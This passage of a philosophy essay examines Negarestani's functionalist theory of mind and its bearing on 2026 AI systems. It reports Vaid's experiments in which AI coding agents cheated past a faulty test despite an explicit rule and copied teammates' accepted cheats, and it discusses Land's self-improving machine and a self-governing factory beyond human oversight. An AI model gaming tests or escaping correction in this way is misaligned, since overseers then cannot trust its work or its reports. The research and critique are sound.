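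Negarestani draws on Turing to oppose the view that the functions of mind cannot leave the human body. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing discussed what he called "arguments from various disabilities", which claim that no machine will ever do things such as make mistakes, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He suspected that people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. Negarestani concludes that whatever matters about human beings is a set of activities, including perceiving, reasoning and acting for a purpose, which something else could take over. This goes further than Turing's reply, which removes a bad reason for saying that machines cannot do these things but leaves each ability still to be rebuilt.

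Negarestani expects a rebuilt mind to differ from the original, because a function changes when it has to meet the demands of a new setting. He compares this to a shadow that grows until it eclipses the body that cast it. But if a function is what a thing does, and what it does keeps changing, it is hard to say when the thing has stopped being a mind. He can reply that revising itself is one of the things a mind does, but then he needs some limit on the revisions, or any change would count as progress.

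Negarestani does limit which materials can realize a mind, in line with the constrained version of multiple realizability. In the second part of *What Is Philosophy?*, published in e-flux, he borrows the idea of a recipe from Sellars's reading of Plato. A recipe has the form "to make this product, in these circumstances, one ought to do that", and a cook can vary the ingredients only within limits. Anyone who wants to make a thinker from new materials must therefore find out what the body and evolution contribute to human thought, even though Negarestani refuses to treat them as its essence. He adds that a social system, and not only a gadget, could realize thought.

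### Rules and the patterns that carry them

The norms in this account come from Brandom. Kanzi's word "ball" has a meaning because speakers keep score of what follows from it. Sellars requires that something in nature carry those norms, because a rule that made no difference to what anyone did would not govern anything. He wrote that "espousal of principles is reflected in uniformities of performance". For example, people who accept that lightning brings thunder tend to expect thunder after lightning, and this tendency is a physical fact about them.

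Sellars also thought that language pictures the world, in a sense that he explained with a robot that moves about and prints marks on a tape. It prints "::, 9, 15" when there is lightning at place 9 and time 15. If it regularly records lightning and then, a little later, thunder nearby, it prints a general sentence that connects the two. When we translate "::" as "lightning", we are saying what role the mark plays, as when we say that "rot" means red. But we can also treat the tape as a physical object and compare the arrangement of its marks with the arrangement of events outside. A map works in the same way, since the distances between its dots correspond to the distances between the cities, even though a dot does not look like a city.

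For Sellars, the robot's marks could not mean what our words mean unless this physical correspondence was already in place. The correspondence connects a language to the world in a way that does not depend on anyone's opinion, which Brandom's scorekeepers seem to lack. But as the essay in Glass Bead acknowledges, we could correlate marks with events in any number of ways. Richard Rorty and other followers of Sellars gave up picturing for this reason. Sellars replied that natural selection limits the possibilities, because creatures with poor pictures of their surroundings do badly. Selection probably rules out wild correlations, but it is doubtful that only one remains. Roden's objection about addition was similar, because the facts there also fitted more than one rule.

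Triple Ampersand's reviewer notes that Negarestani departs from Sellars on the details of picturing and treats it more computationally, based on how phrases fit inside other phrases. But Negarestani keeps Sellars's distinction between how thinking physically happens and what thoughts are as things governed by rules. In a passage that Moynihan quotes from the book, he welcomes physical accounts of the first but calls it a "category mistake" to expect them to explain the second. He therefore holds that a mind needs no particular material, but its material must be organized well enough to keep track of the world and sustain a practice of correction.

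### Brandom's test for artificial intelligence

Brandom gave a definite form to the question of whether a machine could take part in such a practice. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he asked whether the ability to use a language can be broken down into abilities that a creature without a language could have.

An algorithm is one way to get a new ability from existing ones. A pupil who can multiply and subtract can learn long division as a procedure that uses these abilities in the right order, so she needs no separate talent for dividing. If talking could be built from non-linguistic abilities in the same way, a machine that had them could talk by following the procedure. Brandom thought that defenders of AI should claim that talking can be built this way, and that they did not also have to claim that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. The other way is training. A toddler who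 can make sounds and respond to correction will usually learn to talk, although nobody can write down the steps that lead from those abilities to talking. Training also depends on the trainee, and a parrot given the same lessons would learn less.

Brandom doubted that the algorithmic route would work, because speakers who revise a belief must ignore an enormous number of irrelevant connections. Almost any belief can bear on any other in the right circumstances, but when John learned about the lamp in his shop, he had to reconsider the colours of his ties and not their prices. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's extreme example is the "fridgeon", a particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, and everyone is right to ignore this change. Brandom argued that one can ignore only what one could attend to, and that only a language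 user could attend to fridgeons. The ability to ignore them would then itself be linguistic, so the algorithm could not start from it.

This argument is clever but not conclusive. A dog that never notices fridgeons has no need to ignore them, so the problem arises only for a creature that already has the words. A defender of the algorithm could say that the procedure produces the words and the ability to ignore their useless applications together. Brandom's doubt also does not rule out the training route.

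Negarestani mostly sides with training, since Kanzi learns to speak from guardians who correct it. In *The Labor of the Inhuman* he shared Brandom's aim of breaking reasoning down into simpler practical abilities, but he does not think that assembling them is enough. *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation between Negarestani and Mackay at the book's launch, discusses the view that every aspect of mind could be built "algorithm-by-algorithm". Negarestani answers that accumulating learning algorithms alone would not produce objective criteria or a systematic way of revising one's views, because what matters is how the processes fit together. His answer leaves open whether an algorithm could fit them together, so he and Brandom may disagree about how much computation could do.

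### Is thought an algorithm?

The philosopher Keti Chukhrov believes that Negarestani credits computation with too much. *The philosophical disability of reason*, published in Radical Philosophy in 2020, groups him with the theorist Luciana Parisi. In Chukhrov's reading, both look for a function in the human mind that has no continuity with experience, history or mortality, and Negarestani thinks an algorithm could form concepts and give thoughts their objects. Chukhrov also reads him as treating philosophers' doubts about the powers of reason as a failure, whereas Chukhrov thinks those doubts created philosophy. Chukhrov contrasts both theorists with the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who argued in the 1960s, when cybernetics was fashionable, that no algorithm could emulate reason.

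Negarestani's remark about accumulating algorithms answers part of this, and so does Kanzi's need for other speakers. The charge about history also seems wrong, because in the Turing talk he says the mind has a history rather than a nature. But he does endorse computationalism, and in the book he presents language as computation. He defends this by arguing that computation need not be a closed procedure running from input to output. In the interactive kind he favours, each participant's next step depends on what the other does. Chukhrov could fairly say that this is still computation. The reviewer in Triple Ampersand complains from the opposite side that a computationalist should have said more about undecidability, the fact that for some well-defined questions no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

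Chukhrov's objection about mortality is stronger. Negarestani writes that thought "is not a servant of the life that death's inevitability expropriates", and Kanzi's education does not seem to require it to be mortal. If people reason as they do partly because they have limited time and can lose one another, a curriculum that leaves this out may produce a different kind of reasoner. Negarestani would probably accept that and ask why the difference should disqualify such a reasoner.

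Erkan (2020), in *Mentality and Object*, raises other difficulties, including one about obligation. Erkan finds it baffling that Negarestani's formal account of dialogue includes no theory of moral law, since such a theory might have answered Philippa Foot's question of how a "should" can bind people regardless of what they want. The rules of a dialogue bind its participants but do not explain why anyone has to take part.

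Erkan's larger objection is to functionalism in general, on the grounds that we can have experiences without thinking about them and that something in our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character, is essential to experience. To separate experience from function, Erkan uses Ned Block's example of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Data's states play the same everyday roles as ours, but his brain is made of silicon, and Block says we have no idea what would justify believing either that he is conscious or that he is not. Erkan also cites binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and one image replaces the other at unpredictable moments. This can happen in fruit flies, so it does not seem to need much thought. But it can also happen with images that a person does not consciously see, so rivalry on its own is poor evidence of experience without thought. Erkan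 is committed to the view that biology is essential and thinks neuroscience will probably support it, but does not claim that neuroscience has already shown it.

Negarestani can reply that he is explaining sapience rather than sentience, and that Data would be sapient if he could defend his claims. This reply defends his account of judgment, but it fits less well with the thesis that mind is *only* what it does, unless feeling is not part of mind. Sellars kept sensations out of his functional account for this reason, but Negarestani defines even Kanzi's first impressions by their function. Kanzi could therefore pass through every stage, from the ball behind the box to the marshmallow, and the account would still not settle whether Kanzi tasted anything.

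## AI systems of 2025 and 2026: what the account implies for machine minds

For Negarestani, a machine has a mind in the full sense if it can bind itself by norms, which means that it can justify its commitments, accept criticism of them and revise them. Whether Kanzi can taste a marshmallow does not decide whether it has such a mind. A machine that cannot bind itself by norms does not count as a reasoner, however well it performs or however powerful it is.

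Suppose John's tie shop uses a chatbot to describe the ties (the example is not Negarestani's). A customer complains that a tie the chatbot called green is blue. A chatbot that agrees with every complaint is not accepting criticism, because it would also have agreed if the customer had been wrong. To meet the criterion, it would have to ask what light the customer saw the tie in, then withdraw its description if the answer warranted that and keep it otherwise. We could observe all of this, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot holds itself to a standard or whether its makers have only built it to behave as if it did.

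### Duties to artificial agents

In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, which Triple Ampersand published in December 2025, Negarestani writes that the human "is not biologically owned". He calls it a normative entitlement, which anything that learns to judge can in principle acquire. *The Labor of the Inhuman* had treated being human as a commitment. The later essay adds that whoever ascribes rational agency to a machine takes on obligations to recognize it, not to dominate it and not to revive slavery in a new form. On this account, people must not treat a machine as a tool if it can bind itself by norms.

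In the same essay, Negarestani denies authority to any system that nobody can question. He thinks that a system we can only admire, fear or obey is a sovereign, not a partner in reasoning, and that calling it superintelligent only grants it a sovereign's authority. He expects Land's followers to object that he wants to make the future a slave of the present. He answers that a machine need not obey our norms, but its power must stay intelligible enough for someone to correct it. He does not require that we understand every step in advance.

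This demand does not depend on his theory of mind. If a hospital uses software to rank patients for surgery, a patient should be able to contest the ranking whether or not the software has a mind. The duty not to treat an agent as a tool does depend on the theory, and it is hard to apply. If Lauer is right that we recognize speakers by keeping score with them, people who treat a system as a tool will hold its owner responsible for everything it produces, and so will never gather evidence that they are wrong. Negarestani gives no procedure for doubtful cases. The duty also rests on sapience, so it would not protect a machine that could suffer but not argue, though other moral reasons might.

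Negarestani does not seem to think that current models qualify as minds. In his view, people act without fully knowing where they came from, but are still responsible for where they are going. He thinks a model differs because we can describe its origins, though it does not remember them, and it "projects futures it cannot want". He asserts this without argument, which is odd for a functionalist. If wanting is a role, we would have to look at what a model does to find out whether anything in it plays that role.

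### Operational agency without sapience

Ten months later Negarestani changed his mind about where AI is heading, in a reply to a thought experiment about a company with no people. Jay (2026), in *The Superdark Factory*, announced the paper that presents this thought experiment, written with Marek Poliks and three others. The company decides what to make, how and why, and improves itself too quickly for anyone to follow. Its architect first sets the conditions under which it organizes itself, and can then influence it only at its boundary, through a charter that the company helps to revise.

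In *A Darkness unto Itself* (2026), in TripleAmpersand Journal, Negarestani says that current AI systems can gain operational agency, the capacity to act and reorganize themselves, without the rational integration he associates with sapience. Such a system could operate without ever justifying or revising a commitment in the light of reasons. He keeps the criterion from *Intelligence and Spirit* as a test of rational agency but no longer takes the book's developmental picture as the likely path of AI.

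This is a large concession, because Kanzi became more capable by becoming a better reasoner among its guardians, so its capability was some evidence of its mind. If a system can be capable without having a mind, impressive performance is much weaker evidence of one. The concession also weakens a reassurance in the book. In *Spirit in the Crypt*, a review that defends Land, Le (2019) quotes Negarestani's claim that the ideals of machines with concepts and autonomy will "necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason", and takes it to mean that we need not fear a malevolent artificial general intelligence. The reassurance was never strong, since people who can reason also do terrible things, and it does not cover a system that acts without being able to reason.

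Negarestani's main argument against the factory concerns self-knowledge. Its authors claim that a description of the factory's inner workings is of little practical use to an outside observer. They infer that no part of the factory should be able to form a working model of the whole, and therefore that the factory's identity must come from outside. Negarestani accepts that the factory may lack a complete description of itself, but it could still have partial ones that are good enough for revising a particular part. Its authors already assume something like this when they let the factory reckon costs and returns by what it depends on and what it can do.

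For Negarestani, a rational agent needs only some capacity to reconsider the terms on which it has been acting. John, in Sellars's example, has no idea how his visual system works, but he knows that he used to trust the lamp in his shop, and that is enough to change how he judges the colors of ties. But a fault sensor also gives a machine partial information about itself, and few people would call that rational agency. Negarestani needs a self-model that the agent can use as a reason, and the phrase "some capacity" leaves open how much of one is enough.

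He has another objection to fixing the factory's identity from outside. The authors define the factory by its relations rather than its parts, and those relations keep changing after the architect first decides where the factory begins and ends. If so, that decision cannot permanently settle what the factory is.

### A theorem signed by Claude

Two findings came out after the October essay, so Negarestani did not discuss them there, and what follows applies his criterion without his authority.

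On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that solves the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator maps it into itself. In finitely many dimensions, every complex linear operator has an invariant line. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, must also have a nonzero invariant closed subspace smaller than the whole space. Claude constructed a bounded operator that has no such subspace.

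*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 5 November an internal Claude model working on the invariant subspace problem read a construction that OpenAI had used for an easier problem. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator apart. Claude coupled copies of the same block by small perturbations, and had a proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the proof and helped improve its wording. The paper acknowledges the debt to OpenAI.

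The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. People have to judge whether the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind, because no machine checks that. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers and unpacked the definitions to confirm that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also written a walkthrough for human readers.

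Claude has therefore done part of what Negarestani asks, since strangers can check its reasons without trusting it or Anthropic. The rest is to accept a loss when an objection succeeds and to change how one acts in future, as Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen did after a failed attempt on the same problem. In January 2013 they announced a proof of the opposite answer. Within days somebody found a gap they could not close, so they withdrew the paper and promised to announce nothing more until other specialists had reviewed it. In 2016 they published the part of their work that was still sound.

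Nobody has found a gap in Claude's proof, so nobody has seen how Claude would respond to one. If someone found a gap, Anthropic would presumably withdraw the paper, so it is unclear whose commitment the result is. Valid reasons alone cannot settle this, because a program that searched blindly through strings of symbols might also find a valid proof without holding anything as a reason. Claude's use of the OpenAI construction is better evidence, because Claude took an existing idea and changed the part that would not serve its purpose. But this is stronger evidence of skill in reasoning about operators than of Claude holding itself answerable for the result.

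### Cheating in teams of AI agents

Vaid's experiments come closer to testing whether AI agents respond to correction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade writing code to get past it. In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

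Rejecting cheats did little to stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, which the record nearly always marked as rejected.

The marks still had an effect, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Some agents also wrote that earlier records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable", which sounds like an appeal to entitlement. But they already had a rule that forbade the cheat, and they let a teammate's success override it. It is as if everyone in John's shop kept calling the blue tie green because a customer had once bought it as green. Vaid also mentions a simpler explanation, that agents found a working method in the record. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal which explanation is right,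 since it can leave out what caused the behaviour.

None of this proves that the agents are outside the space of reasons, since people also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. Negarestani points out that cheating only makes sense against a background of rules. But those rules may belong to the experimenters rather than the agents, just as the standard that makes a thermostat faulty belongs to its owner.

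The agents also saw a teammate's cheats marked "rejected", whereas Negarestani's criterion is about having someone explain what is wrong with one's own code. Vaid's warnings are closer to that, because an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. Without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. So these agents responded better to an explanation than to a rejection, at least while nobody had accepted the cheat. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

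One model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved differently. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it challenged the standard and gave its reason. Vaid suggests that training may partly explain this. That should not count against the model on Negarestani's account, since Kanzi also owes its standards to its upbringing. We would learn more by falsely telling the model that the test was sound and seeing whether it defended its report. Vaid also mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another.

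### Do language models make commitments?

Philosophers who apply Brandom's work to language models have asked whether the models support his theory of meaning and whether they do what he thinks speakers do. These two questions are easy to confuse.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) takes up the first by comparing the models with Brandom's account of inference, substitution and anaphora (the way a word such as "it" picks up an earlier one), which explains meaning without starting from reference to things. Brandom distinguished three strengths of inferentialism. The weak form holds that inferential connections are necessary for meaning. The strong form holds that they are sufficient, provided that we include the moves from perception into language and from language into action. Hyper-inferentialism leaves those moves out and holds that connections between sentences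 are sufficient on their own. The paper mainly concerns text-only models, and suggests that models which also take in images could fit the strong form.

That seems right but incomplete. Agents that run code and submit it now also make something like Sellars's language-exit moves. But a model could show that much of what we mean can be recovered from how sentences connect without meaning anything itself, because it could represent people's commitments without having any of its own.

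*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) answers no to the second question. It uses Brandom to argue that models produce candidate moves in the exchange of reasons, while people decide what standing those moves have. Keeping score requires taking part in a practice whose participants assess one another and answer to one another. The paper calls this difference between models and people structural, so on this view a better model would still only contribute text to other people's practice.

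This is too neat as a description of what happens in 2026. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer decided the standing of the cheats, and the other agents adjusted their behaviour to the record. A defender could reply that the reviewer applied a standard people had set and that nobody held it to account for its verdicts. That reply is fair, but it makes the asymmetry depend on how people have arranged the practice. Negarestani leaves room for a different arrangement, in which models could also challenge their assessors and answer for their own assessments. Whether a model could sustain both is still an open question.

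### The dispute with Land and Le

All this depends on the assumption that a mind must be able to give reasons. Nick Land expects technology and capitalism to produce an intelligence beyond human comprehension, and Le defends Land against *Intelligence and Spirit*, although the book never names him. Negarestani had accused antihumanists of mistaking local features of human beings for fixed and universal ones. Le replies that Negarestani is himself the disguised humanist, because he mistakes one local kind of intelligence, the kind that reasons through discussion, for the only kind.

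Le takes the example of bitcoin from Land. Many computers keep copies of a ledger of payments and refuse any payment that spends the same coin twice, so no bank has to vouch for a payment and nobody has to argue about it. Land concludes that an automatic procedure can separate the real from the fake better than discussion, which is open to error and bias. Le adds that intelligence might also emerge from large numbers of simple connected units, without the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

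The ledger settles only whether a payment is valid under its rules. If a thief steals Anna's key and spends her coins, the payment is valid even though she has been robbed. People also have to choose the rules. When bitcoin's users disagreed about the size of its blocks in 2017, the currency split in two, and nothing in the ledger could show which side was right. Triple Ampersand's essay makes a similar point about market prices, which Land treats as a test of what works. Negarestani answers that a price is a signal and not a reason, because it also reflects scarcity, coercion and who holds power.

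Le's point about simple connected units has held up better. Today's language models are networks of such units, and nobody wrote out rules of grammar or inference for them. But they learned from an enormous record of people talking to one another, so their success does not show that intelligence is possible without language.

Land also argues, without relying on bitcoin, that because we need intelligence to get whatever we want, we really want intelligence. A machine that understood this, he says, would devote itself to self-improvement and would out-compete the others. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen rather than to write. His reply refutes Land's inference but doesn't show that Land's machine would lose to its competitors.

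Negarestani says that out-competing would not matter, because the word describes what survives, not whether it *ought* to. Vaid's experiments happen to illustrate this. The faulty test rejected correct code and accepted code that cheated, so incorrect code won. Le could say that the test was a bad filter and that the faulty programs would eventually fail in the real world. But he would then be judging the filter by some standard other than what gets through it.

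Winning can still be evidence. We have good reason to trust a chess engine's move even if the engine cannot explain it, because we agree on what counts as winning and the engine has a long record of winning. Negarestani's slogan is right that results do not determine the standard, but he understates how much we can learn from them once people have chosen one.

Le ends by saying that at some point discussion must give way to demonstration and that "only time will tell". Negarestani thinks this refutes itself, because Le gives a reason while declaring reasons obsolete. But Le can argue for a test other than argument, just as two friends can argue sensibly about whether to settle a question by tossing a coin. The stronger objection is that waiting will show us who is left, and we would still have to ask whether that outcome was good.

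Negarestani also accuses Land of passing off obscurity as authority. He borrows a comparison from Moynihan, who likens today's prophets of superintelligence to Mr Mystic, the lover of darkness in Thomas Love Peacock's satirical novel *Melincourt* (1817). Whether or not the comparison is fair to Land, it does not apply to Le, whose argument is clear enough to answer.

Saying that anything can acquire the entitlement to be human does not answer the charge of disguised humanism either, because Le was objecting to the demand for language, not to a biological requirement. The October essay probably gives Negarestani a better reply, though it requires him to concede a point to Le. If operational agency can grow without sapience, Le was right that very capable systems need not give reasons. Negarestani can grant this and still deny that such systems reason, or that their success gives them any right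 to decide things for us.
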